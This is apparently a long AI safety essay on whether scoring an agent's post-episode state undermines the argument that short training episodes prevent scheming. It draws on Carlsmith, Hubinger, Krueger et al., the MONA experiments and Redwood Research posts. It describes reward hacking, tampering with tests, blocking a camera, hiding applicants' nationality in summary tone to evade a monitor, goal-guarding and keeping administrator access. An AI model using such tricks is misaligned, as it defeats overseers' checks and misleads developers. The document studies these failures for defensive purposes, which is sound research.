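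The test also can't distinguish a narrow check from every troublesome alternative. If a judge forecasts the server's value over the coming weeks and records the forecast at 3 p.m., the agent again has nothing to gain from later events. The same is true of MONA, a training method in which an overseer approves steps for their expected later effects. But an agent rewarded for a high forecast may well choose C. An objective can therefore pass the test, and so satisfy premise 1, while still rewarding the agent for gaining access.

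### Checking the files later

An agent that would let the files disappear at midnight is not quite what the designer wanted. It could even do the job the fast way and schedule the step that overwrites the files for 3:05, after the check. It would then get all 10 points, but the other programs would still fail the next day.

The natural remedy, testing the files the next morning and delaying the update until then, extends the incentivized episode to that morning by Carlsmith's definition, so power during the night becomes useful. For example, other programs might break the files overnight, and administrator access would let the agent prevent this. If the chance of a break is above 40 percent, the expected score for B falls below 6, and C becomes the best action.

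A defender of narrow checks can accept all this and point out that the longer episode still has a definite end. The argument from short episodes then applies to everything after the next morning. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about on-episode reward-seekers. If no AI takeover will be feasible for at least six months, a reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no incentive to help prepare one. It might even report another system's takeover plans if that earned reward. Delaying the check by one night hardly affects this reasoning, though delaying it by a year could defeat it.

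Carlsmith also warns against editing the rewards of past episodes. A model trained this way might come to care that nobody ever changes a certain number in a database, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. A designer who wants the episode to have a definite end should therefore set the time of the check in advance and not change the score afterward.

### Tampering with the check

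The agent may find it easier to change the check than to protect the files. If it takes action A and edits the testing program to report that everything works, it scores 10. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the forms it takes in agents that use tools. According to the survey, automatic checks are also vulnerable because they test only a small part of what developers want and can give very different behaviors the same score.

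An agent can do all this to raise the current hour's score. If so, it has no beyond-episode goal, and by Carlsmith's definition it is not scheming, however much damage it does. Carlsmith also expects such an agent to be easier to expose than a schemer. Developers can openly give it control over its own reward process and watch what it does. An on-episode reward-seeker will take the opportunity, while a schemer may decline it to hide its aims until it can gain more.

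Tampering could still lead to scheming indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can generalize to wider misbehavior, including pretending to be aligned, and that some of this misbehavior survives later safety training. They suggest the model learns to think about the evaluator as separate from the task. A check that is easy to fool might therefore make scheming more likely, even though no update rewards a plan for the future. This is a good reason to protect the check from the agent, but it applies equally to checks on ordinary task performance.

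### The reward and the goal

"Externally scored" describes where the reward comes from, not what the model comes to want. Rewarding a model for files that work at 3 p.m. may not make it want exactly that, just as rewarding a model for gold coins may not make it want gold coins. A model that wants the files to work at 3 p.m. and a model that wants them to work forever can both choose B and score 8.

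The defender's best reply is that training on short episodes always left this possibility open, and that the check does not directly reward the longer goal over the shorter one. If the model that wants the files to work forever spends part of the hour protecting them against next week's dangers, it finishes fewer jobs and loses reward. Developers can also deliberately train the model not to do this.

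The reply is right about direct reward, but goals that earn the same reward may not be equally likely to develop. Carlsmith allows that a goal extending beyond the episode could even earn more reward, for example if it were simpler and left the model more capacity for the task. "Keep the files working" is arguably simpler than "keep the files working until 3 p.m." Experiments are needed to find out how often models learn the goal without the deadline, but without the check, training would have done less to teach the model any goal about the files.

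## The view that short episodes never ruled out beyond-episode goals

A model might come to care about a server's distant future even if nobody ever scored the server's final state. On one view, this was always likely enough to make the argument from short episodes weak. A post-episode term would then change less than either side supposes. It would not introduce a new danger, and a narrow check would preserve little protection, because short episodes never provided much.

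### How a model could come to look past its episode

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls a model's concern with what happens outside its current episode "non-myopia" and describes two ways it can arise. First, developers may use a training process that rewards good performance across episodes. He calls this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training signal favors the wrong thing. Second, the concern may arise even though nothing in training rewards it, which he calls a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger finds this second possibility quite plausible, because agents that care about what happens beyond the episode may be simpler, or easier to find through training, than agents that care only about the current episode.

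One objection to Hubinger was that some of a network's weights presumably determine how far ahead it plans, so training would keep shortening the horizon until it matched the episode. He replied that reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards from step to step within an episode and ignores everything after the episode ends. That boundary may not be obvious to an agent working in the real world, and the natural discount for it to learn is a steady one that continues past the end of the episode. For example, an agent that learned in 60-step episodes to discount by 0.99 per step would still give a reward 200 steps away about 13 percent of its full weight.

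*Non-myopia stories*, the essay with the programming agent that learned to forecast user growth, describes five other routes to non-myopia. Most of its examples involve an imaginary stamp collector, an AI system rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

Selection across episodes is the clearest case of training that rewards planning beyond the episode. Suppose developers train 100 AIs to collect stamps, update each one's weights every 10 days, and every 50 days replace the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The replacement step can favor an AI that gives up stamps in one episode to get more in a later one. Engineers do something similar, less systematically, when they try several training setups and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith expects this kind of pressure to be weak compared with gradient updates.

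The other routes don't need a reward that spans episodes:

- A goal without a deadline may be simpler, as with the goal of keeping the server's files working.
- A language model may imitate a person who has long-term plans, such as the head of a company, and take on the plans along with the manner.
- A collector that cares only about today might accept stamps now in return for a payment tomorrow, then act to make sure that the money arrives.
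- Concern for the future might raise reward within the episode by giving the model a reason to deceive.

The last idea, from Hubinger, poses the most difficulty for the argument from short episodes. Suppose a collector wants only blue stamps and scores poorly because it ignores other colors. Training could correct the goal, or it could make the collector care about blue stamps indefinitely. In the second case, a collector that understood its training would gather stamps of every color so that training wouldn't change its goal. Its score would rise, and lengthening its horizon might take a smaller change to the weights than correcting its goal. Premise 2 doesn't prevent this, because the beyond-episode goal earns more reward than the goal it replaced. However, this assumes that training lengthens the horizon before it corrects the goal, and nobody has shown how often that would happen.

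### A button with a delayed cost

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that care only about the present, gives an example that helps explain when training would remove a long-term goal. In each episode, an agent can press a button. Pressing it adds 1 point to the agent's reward in that episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next.

An agent that cares about its total reward across episodes does not press the button. A policy-gradient algorithm that counts only the current episode's reward pushes it toward pressing, because pressing always adds one point and the loss comes after the episode ends. The argument from short episodes holds in this case, because the agent's concern for the future makes it give up reward in the current episode, and the updates discourage that behavior.

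Without the button, the two kinds of agent may behave identically. A reply beneath the essay defends the example on the grounds that letting one episode affect the next can reveal non-myopia that would otherwise stay hidden. This complicates the advice to give every run a fresh environment, because doing so also removes occasions when an agent with long-term goals would lose reward by acting on them.

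An agent that cares only about the current episode might also leave the button alone, so the button is an imperfect test. If the agent in every episode presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if none presses, each gets 0. An agent might reason that its predecessor thought just as it does, so its own restraint is a sign that the predecessor also held back. The essay calls this reasoning superrationality.

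Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and an agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10 percent, its expected loss from pressing exceeds the 1 point it would gain. Both agents act as if they cared about the future, though neither does.

### Experiments with successive episodes

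Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran the experiments in which Q-learning agents sometimes gave up reward to benefit the next episode. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. It cooperates or defects at each step, and each step counts as a whole episode. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by one point.

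| Action at the previous step | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5, so cooperating yields more reward in the long run. But the researchers set the algorithms to count only the current reward, which is always 0.5 higher for defecting.

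REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned to defect. In this experiment the policy has a single weight, which sets the probability p of defecting. The average change that an update makes to the weight works out as

α × p(1 − p) × ½

where α is the size of the learning step and ½ is the advantage of defecting. The agent draws each action at random from its policy, so for a given policy the action it happens to draw has no connection with what it did before. Defecting is therefore half a point better on average, and the updates keep making it more likely.

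Q-learning estimates the value of each action as the average of the rewards that followed it. In this experiment, the agent chose at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. If it had cooperated and defected equally often at the previous step, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and it would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. The average for cooperating can therefore be as high as the average for defecting. If the agent then switches to defecting, it gains half a point once and loses half a point each time it defects again, which pulls the average for defecting back down.

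Ten of the 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time, several of them at 80 to 90 percent of steps. The behavior persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had given each agent an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and started the agent in the state that follows cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect.

This result is good evidence that designers can be wrong about where an episode ends, but much weaker evidence that models develop long-term goals. The agents kept only two averages, which were distorted by a correlation, and did not represent the future. A further experiment is consistent with this interpretation. When the researchers repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a large population of agents with copies of the best fifth, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though REINFORCE still trained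 each one only on its current reward. This is the outer alignment failure Hubinger describes, in which the training process as a whole rewards performance across episodes. Moving the agents around among copies of the environment, so that a different agent benefited from each cooperative act, greatly reduced cooperation in both setups. This did not work in the researchers' simulation of a news recommender.

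Developers usually train language models with relatives of REINFORCE, so the agents that defected are the better guide to current practice. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) found the same tendency in Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese language model. The experimenters told Kimi that it was playing against an identical copy. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the others. Before training, Kimi sometimes cooperated on the grounds that its copy would reason the same way. But defecting scored one point more than cooperating no matter how many of the other answers cooperated, so training favored defecting.

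After 70 steps of training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. This theory says to consider only what an action causes, not what it is evidence of. Training had therefore weakened the reasoning that might lead a short-sighted agent to leave the button alone. Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 about models that seek reward. If such a model tried to cooperate across episodes, it would give up some reward on the current one, and training would remove the tendency. Redwood Research added that a model could fake this pattern during training, just as it could fake good intentions.

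### An estimate for models that seek reward

Training can apply this pressure only when episodes affect one another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and a co-author consider what follows from this in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 12, 2026). They compare models that want a high score on the current episode with models that want high scores for a larger "self", such as every copy that shares the same weights.

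On this view, a model may already treat all its copies as one self when reinforcement learning begins. Language models first learn from text that often refers to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Developers then train many models to have a consistent character, which may strengthen this tendency. If such a model starts to pursue reward, it might seek reward for all its copies.

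They cite as weak evidence a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. When asked to write instructions for a program that would detect this kind of cheating, the model reasoned about how to subtly weaken them, although nobody would use the program on the current episode. Because the model had been trained to cheat, its behavior is little evidence of what ordinary training produces.

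When episodes are isolated, training does little to correct a broad sense of self. Mallen and the co-author think episodes are mostly isolated in current training, but they expect interaction between episodes to become more common. For example, some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode with its own reward, whether it cheated on a task. A model that cared about later episodes might hide the cheating so that developers wouldn't fix the flaw, but it would lose reward for the false confession. Several copies might also work on the same codebase, with a separate reward for each copy's part. A copy that spent its time helping the others would score worse on its own part.

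This pressure could turn the model into an on-episode reward-seeker. It could also teach the model to goal-guard, so that it stops acting on its concern for later episodes until training is over. The two authors think the first outcome is more likely, partly because the old and new goals differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change to the weights may be enough to turn one into the other. A model that wants reward for all its copies also has many chances to pursue it during training, and each time it does, it risks an update that removes the goal. A model that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would know it could not do so during training, so it would have less reason to take risks.

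For the near future, they tentatively divide reward-seekers as follows:

| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and goal-guards | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode but does not goal-guard | 20% |

These credences apply only to models that already want reward for its own sake, so they are not estimates of how often AI systems in general will scheme. The models that goal-guard come closest to schemers. Those in the last row have a beyond-episode goal but don't use good performance to protect it. Still, the table somewhat supports the view that the argument was already weak, because it puts 45 percent on beyond-episode goals without assuming any reward for later states.

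### Dangerous conduct within one episode

A critic of Carlsmith's report objected that beyond-episode goals are basically unnecessary for the behavior people fear. Suppose an AI system wants good ratings on its current episode and understands how its training works. In a simulated task, it could force the simulated raters into suits that let them give only a thumbs-up. It realizes that the real raters are watching and would mark it down, so it leaves the simulated raters alone. The training updates reinforce that reasoning. Later, in the real world, it sees that it could put the real raters in the suits. The same reasoning now favors doing so, even though the system has never planned past a single episode.

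Carlsmith agreed that this is dangerous, but less so than scheming, particularly when episodes are short and the system may not have time to seize anything before its reward arrives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the danger depends heavily on how long the system believes its episode is. A system that expects its reward as soon as it has built one training environment probably can't overpower anyone by then, but one that regards its entire deployment as a single episode might have months to try.

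Outsiders could also give a reward-seeker a reason to act like a schemer. In February 2026, Redwood Research considered a scenario in which a hostile country promises to reward a model later for what it does now. Developers control the rewards they give, but they can't stop others from making such offers. A model that believed the offer might hide its intentions and, if its job was to monitor other systems, let an attack through.

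These cases are a good reason not to treat the absence of scheming as proof of safety. They are weaker evidence against the argument from short episodes, which is about scheming and does not claim that short-sighted systems are harmless.

### Why weak pressure still counts

Defenders of the argument don't have to show that short episodes make beyond-episode goals impossible. Even slight pressure can matter if it keeps pushing in the same direction. The formula for the REINFORCE agent also covers a simple policy in which one weight sets the probability p of acting for the sake of later episodes:

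average change = α × p(1 − p) × Δ

Here Δ is the average extra reward the agent gets by acting that way. If concern for later episodes makes the agent lose 1 point on one task in a hundred, Δ is −0.01. The training pressure against the behavior is then a fiftieth as strong as in the prisoner's dilemma, but over enough episodes it could make the behavior rare. A real network is far more complicated, and a model that has learned to goal-guard can avoid the loss altogether. So the pressure matters most early on, before the model understands its training well enough to protect its goals.

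Scheming may also be harder to maintain through training. *Fitness-Seekers* observes that schemers and reward-seekers score about equally well in training, so reward alone does not determine which of them training produces. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether a high score still serves its long-term goal. If a high score always does during training, the schemer never uses the reasoning that would lead it to act differently, and it might lose that reasoning. This would favor a model that simply wants the score.

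A post-episode term can reverse the pressure, as in the server example. The table gives the difference in reward between the best option that keeps administrator access and the best option that doesn't. In the middle column, keeping access takes time, as in action C. In the last column, the agent can keep access without finishing fewer jobs.

| Reward | Access takes time | Access takes no time |
|---|---|---|
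| Task reward only | −4 | 0 |
| Task reward with a 5-point deduction for broken files | −2 | 0 |
| Task reward plus continuation value | +13 | +15 |

If access takes no time, a term that measures continuation value creates a 15-point advantage where there was none. The claim that a post-episode term changes little is therefore reasonable for the file check but wrong for a term that measures continuation value. Weaker original pressure against long-term plans would also offset less of a new reward for them.

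Another critic of Carlsmith's report made a related point about premise 1. No update can respond to events after the episode, but designers could still use rewards during the episode to push the model toward caring about those events. They could reward behavior that suggests the model cares, or look inside the network for signs of such concern and reward those. Carlsmith accepts that it is natural to describe training as pushing directly toward a longer-term goal when that goal earns more reward than a shorter one.

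However, any agent that keeps access gets the 15 points, whatever its goal, including one whose only goal is a high score for the hour.

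## Whether the later state is forecast or observed

The points for keeping access represent what the agent could do on the server over the following weeks, which nobody can determine by inspecting the machine when the hour ends. To score it, a designer has to either wait and observe what happens or ask someone for a forecast. The choice affects which plans training rewards, even if both methods are meant to score the same later state.

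### Three ways to score the server

A program that reads the files when the task ends at 3 p.m. is again the narrow check. The update depends on the files' condition at that moment, so the agent gains only by keeping them intact until then or by tampering with the program.

Under observed scoring, someone inspects the server a month later and uses the result to update the agent. The update then depends on everything that affects the result, including the files, the staff, the other programs and the inspection itself. The agent can gain by influencing any of these at any time during the month, because the incentivized episode now lasts that long.

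Under forecast scoring, an overseer predicts at 3 p.m. what the inspection would find, and the training algorithm uses her prediction immediately. Because the update depends on what she believes at that time, the agent gains by influencing her evidence or her judgment, and nothing that happens on the server later can change its reward.

A hypothetical fourth option, action D, shows the difference. Like action B, it leaves the files intact, but the agent also installs a hidden program that will replace any failure report with a clean one. Installing it takes time, so one more job goes unfinished and the agent loses a point. A clean report after a month earns 5 points. Without the hidden program, an intact server has a 60 percent chance of a clean report, so the expected bonus for B is 3 points.

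| Scoring method | B: leaves files intact | D: also hides later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files at 3 p.m. | 8 | 7 |
| Observe the report after a month | 8 + 3 = 11 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Forecast by an overseer who misses the hidden program | 8 + 3 = 11 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

Observed scoring rewards D because the trick works, even if nobody discovers it. Under forecast scoring, D takes time and earns no credit, because the overseer doesn't know about the program. If she noticed it, she could mark D down further. But she will reward any later benefit that she foresees and values, which may include the administrator access in action C.

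### How MONA works

Researchers at Google DeepMind based a training method on this difference, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*). Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, later gave the version of the argument from short episodes quoted earlier. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an unwanted plan that takes at least two steps. Action D is such a plan if the agent installs the program at one step and collects the reward at a later one.

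In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected value of v(next state)

where r is the immediate reward and v is the continuation value, counted only to the end of the episode. Because of v, a payoff at a late step can reinforce the early step that prepared it.

Myopic optimization removes v, so the agent maximizes only r(s, a). It then has no incentive to set up a later hack, but also none to do useful preparation.

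MONA restores the useful preparation by adding a second reward:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a handwritten rule. The overseer can take any amount of time and do a good deal of research, but should not look at what the action actually leads to.

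When an episode is one step long and f is a forecast, the objective with a post-episode term takes this form. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that adds the task rewards over the next M steps to the overseer's approval of the state reached, which has the same form as the server agent's objective. They expect a larger M to make the agent more capable and give it more room for multi-step hacks.

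Their Theorem 3.1 identifies what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. It applies a rule from Everitt and colleagues that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from an action to the state it produces, from there to every later state, and from each state to a reward that counts toward utility. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count toward utility, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state its action directly produces, but no later state or reward.

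Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to mislead its overseer, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The proof also assumes that later states do not directly affect the approval, so the overseer must not wait to see what happens before giving it.

The theorem also does not establish what a trained model will want. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident, if that step brings an immediate reward, and then be close enough to the end to finish it. They therefore could not prove that myopic optimization rules out any particular class of hacks, though they consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search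 for hacks.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems by first writing ten tests, each with an input and its expected output, and then writing a program. It was rewarded for how many of those tests the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but deliberately not for how much of the problem they covered. This grade was the approval reward, and it had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

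Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but in ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that had made that reward easy to earn. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. For example, one problem asks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If every triangle in the tests does, a program that always answers "True" will pass.

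Under MONA, only the grade for the tests reinforced the test-writing step, so the model gained nothing by writing easy tests. It earned less measured reward than under ordinary training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests, even though the grader could not detect the hack.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. The model could still write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. A companion post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, argues that single-step hacks are more likely to produce useless behavior than dangerous behavior. Whether that holds depends on how much an agent can do in a step. If the server agent's designer treats the whole hour as one step, the agent has an hour to plan how to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps much shorter than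 an agent would need to do unacceptable harm, but they admit that nobody knows how short that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

Another experiment used a four-by-four board with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects this. But the agent earns 1 point for every box it pushes in, so it does better by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and a run has at most 50 steps, so the extra steps deduct at most half a point, which is less than the point it earns for the second box.

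The researchers worked out the best way to play under the reward they intended, which gives a point for the first box and takes one away for the second. They then approved each action according to how valuable the resulting state would be if the agent played that way from then on. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some horizon.

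*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports numbers for a version of this task in which the agent is a neural network. The numbers come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval based on the intended reward | 0% | 99.9% |

The experiment shows a very clear difference, but in a small, simple world where the approval was calculated from the correct solution. Someone overseeing a company's server would not have the correct solution to work from.

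### When the overseer looks at the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on results. A model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarized an application for a later decision-maker, and a monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone, earning 1 point for a decision that matched the recorded answer and losing 1 for a mismatch. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's income and expenses predicted the recorded answer 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model that didn't use nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

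Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case, the recorded answer was to accept a Welsh teacher, and the model's summary described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary gave the same facts in a more doubtful tone. Under MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

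The researchers then replaced the monitor's approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which was no longer learning, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, and the frozen model acted on it without being asked to. The optimization was still myopic, but the approval now depended on the frozen model's decision, so the agent could gain by influencing that decision.

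A post-episode reward based on observing the later state has the same weakness. Suppose the company's staff take over the server when the hour-long episode ends, and the designer scores the agent by how the next week goes. The agent does nothing more after the handover, but it can still gain by leaving the staff misleading notes that improve the measured result.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

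| How the overseer arrives at approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | The agent gets no credit for plans she could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The agent gets credit only for benefits she can foresee |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only that the score will be high |
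| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without realizing it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except for anything the simulator leaves out |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The method is the same as ordinary training |

The MONA paper suggests that overseers will often do best to predict an action's usefulness without watching what follows, and its main experiments used approval of this kind. Such overseers can miss good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who gave credit only for what she could foresee would not have approved it. The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes were still fairly easy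 to notice and correct.

Farquhar and colleagues left this range of designs for others to test, and Heath has begun testing them with the camera task. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The difference between the two predictions served as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed at the task.

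That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent could rarely push even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to learn the hack, which involves blocking a camera and pushing in two. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath describes the runs as small pilots and attributes the poor performance to too little optimization. The approach also requires examples of the hack to train the second classifier, whereas MONA was designed for hacks that nobody has recognized.

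### What an accurate forecast would teach

The prediction market in the table illustrates how a forecast can reintroduce a hack even when nobody observes the outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

The MONA paper proves a theorem about the limiting case, in which approval equals the exact future reward under the best possible policy. MONA then produces a policy that is optimal for the full task, by the same reasoning as the continuation-value identity. Farquhar and colleagues welcome this because it proves that a short-sighted agent can be fully competent. But the theorem applies to whatever reward the overseer forecasts. In the camera task, an exact forecast of the flawed reward, which gives a point for every box, would teach the one-step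 agent to block the camera. MONA avoided this because the researchers forecast the intended reward instead.

The update formula gives a more general comparison. If an overseer's forecast replaces the observed score, the average update changes by

α × λ × average of [ e × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where e is the error of the forecast, and α, λ and π are the step size, the weight on the term and the policy, as before. This average is zero if the expected error is the same for every action the agent could take in a given situation, because adding the same amount to every action's reward favors none of them. Forecast scoring therefore trains an agent differently from observed scoring only when the overseer misjudges some actions more than others.

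In the server example, her forecast for B is right on average, but her forecast for D is 2 points too low. The agent prefers B only because of that error. If she became better at predicting reports without becoming more suspicious of them, the agent would go back to D. She could also keep the agent from choosing D by forecasting something better than a clean report, such as whether the server will really work, and the protection would then come from what she chooses to forecast.

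In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith considers the extreme case of perfect prediction. He imagines a model that acts at time 1 and thereby obtains some gold coins at time 5. If training waits for the coins, the update comes at time 6. If a supervisor predicts the coins at time 2, she can make the update at time 3. When her predictions are perfect, the two updates are identical, as though information about the coins had traveled back in time. Carlsmith grants that if the incentivized episode lasts until time 5 when training waits, it plausibly does so when the supervisor predicts perfectly. He still limits his definition to ordinary causes.

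The restriction keeps the definition simple, but it can't make the training safer, because identical updates produce identical models. If observing an agent's results over ten years would teach it to care about the next decade, perfect forecasts of those results would teach it the same thing in an hour. Carlsmith recognizes this, and adds that if a supervisor can reliably tell whether a model is pursuing long-term profit, and rewards it for doing so, one might reasonably call long-term profit the goal that the training specifies, even though the profit comes after the episode.

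Real overseers can often foresee the ordinary effects of good work, such as a server that keeps running, but they are much worse at foreseeing effects that an agent tries to conceal. Forecast scoring therefore rewards visible long-term benefits, which could encourage a model to care about the future. But a model that spends part of its hour on a secret plan for next month loses reward, however well the plan would have worked. Observed scoring rewards such a plan if it succeeds before the inspection. This gives forecasts an advantage against scheming, which relies on plans hidden from overseers.

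### Whether the incentivized episode is a sound concept

The critic who pointed out that designers could reward signs of long-term concern also thinks the incentivized episode is a confused idea. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, the critic objects to the claim that training, by definition, does not directly pressure a model to care about anything after the episode. A definition can determine which events affect the updates, but not which concerns the updates encourage. The critic suggests the name "incentivizing episode", since the events of the episode incentivize something, and what they incentivize is a separate question.

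The critic also doubts that directness matters. If keeping one quantity small reliably keeps another small, then someone who controls the first also controls the second. It makes no difference which one they handle directly, only how reliable the connection is. Training puts pressure on a model to look beyond its episode if high reward within the episode makes a beyond-episode goal more likely, even if it doesn't make one necessary. Developers might be able to counteract this pressure by deliberately training against it, but the critic still counts it as pressure.

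The critic is unsure how often training would favor longer goals over shorter ones, and allows that the correction may only change "this can't happen" to "this is rare". Carlsmith says that his concept is hard to define precisely and invites others to improve it. His main distinction still holds, because it is useful to know which events can affect an update. Seizing control of next month's inspection can raise an agent's score only if the reward is based on observation rather than a forecast.

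For post-episode terms, though, the proposed name is better. When an overseer scores an hour's work by its expected effects over ten years, everything that creates the incentive happens within the hour, but the incentive may be to care about the whole decade. Premise 1 of the argument from short episodes, that updates never directly reward caring about later events, is then true only in the narrow sense that no later event causes an update, which is less reassuring the better the forecasts are.

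### Chains of short forecasts

Developers may want better forecasts and ask AI systems for them. But if developers always grade a model soon after it answers, a model whose only goal is a high score has little reason to forecast the distant future honestly. It will score higher by giving an answer that looks impressive when it is graded.

Arun proposes a remedy for this in *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research. Suppose that in August someone wants to know who will win a November election, and the model responds only to rewards that arrive within about a month.

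1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will forecast on September 7 about its own October forecast.
2. On September 7, it predicts what it will forecast on October 7. The developers reward the August answer for how closely it matches this one.
3. On October 7, it forecasts the election. The developers reward the September answer in the same way.
4. On November 7, the result is known, and the developers use it to reward the October answer.

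The October answer has to match reality, the September answer has to match October's, and so on back to August. If the model in August can foresee a mistake it would make in October, it should also expect its October self to have an incentive to avoid it. Its best strategy at every step is therefore to forecast the real result.

Arun compares this to temporal difference learning, a family of methods that improve an estimate by comparing it with the next one. With no rewards along the way and no discounting, the update is

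V(now) ← V(now) + α × [ V(next) − V(now) ]

Suppose the model gives a candidate a 60 percent chance in August, 55 percent in September and 70 percent in October, and the candidate wins. The three differences are −5, +15 and +30 points, which add up to 40, the full error of the August forecast. Each difference can be calculated after a month, without waiting three months for the full error.

A designer could use such forecasts to score the state of a server, or of anything else an agent leaves behind. This would allow fast updates that still draw on information about real long-term results. It would also tend to remove the errors that make forecast scores differ from observed scores, including those that keep an agent from profiting from a hidden trick.

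Arun warns against training other systems to maximize these forecasts. A system rewarded for a good predicted measurement has a reason to produce that measurement by any means, including tampering, and an accurate forecaster will predict a good measurement when the tampering is going to succeed. Arun gives the example of a thief who steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The forecaster might also learn to cooperate with its future selves to make their rewards easier to earn, though Arun is uncertain how serious this risk is.

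The proposal has further weaknesses even if developers use it only to answer questions. If AI systems might take control before the last step, the model could start giving the answers that those systems would reward. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they will not, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast proves accurate. If the model expects each later answer to lean one way, the bias can build up along the chain, although each step also gives training a chance to correct it. The model also has to believe that its developers will carry out the later steps.

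Redwood Research's essay on models that aim to do well in training suggests using chained forecasts to get more useful work from these models, but warns of two dangers. A model that learns to respond to long-term measurements may become easier for outsiders to influence with long-term promises, and if it manipulates those measurements, the results could be more catastrophic. The essay therefore advises developers not to let long-term incentives make up most of a model's incentives.

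## Whether the term measures a fixed fact or future value

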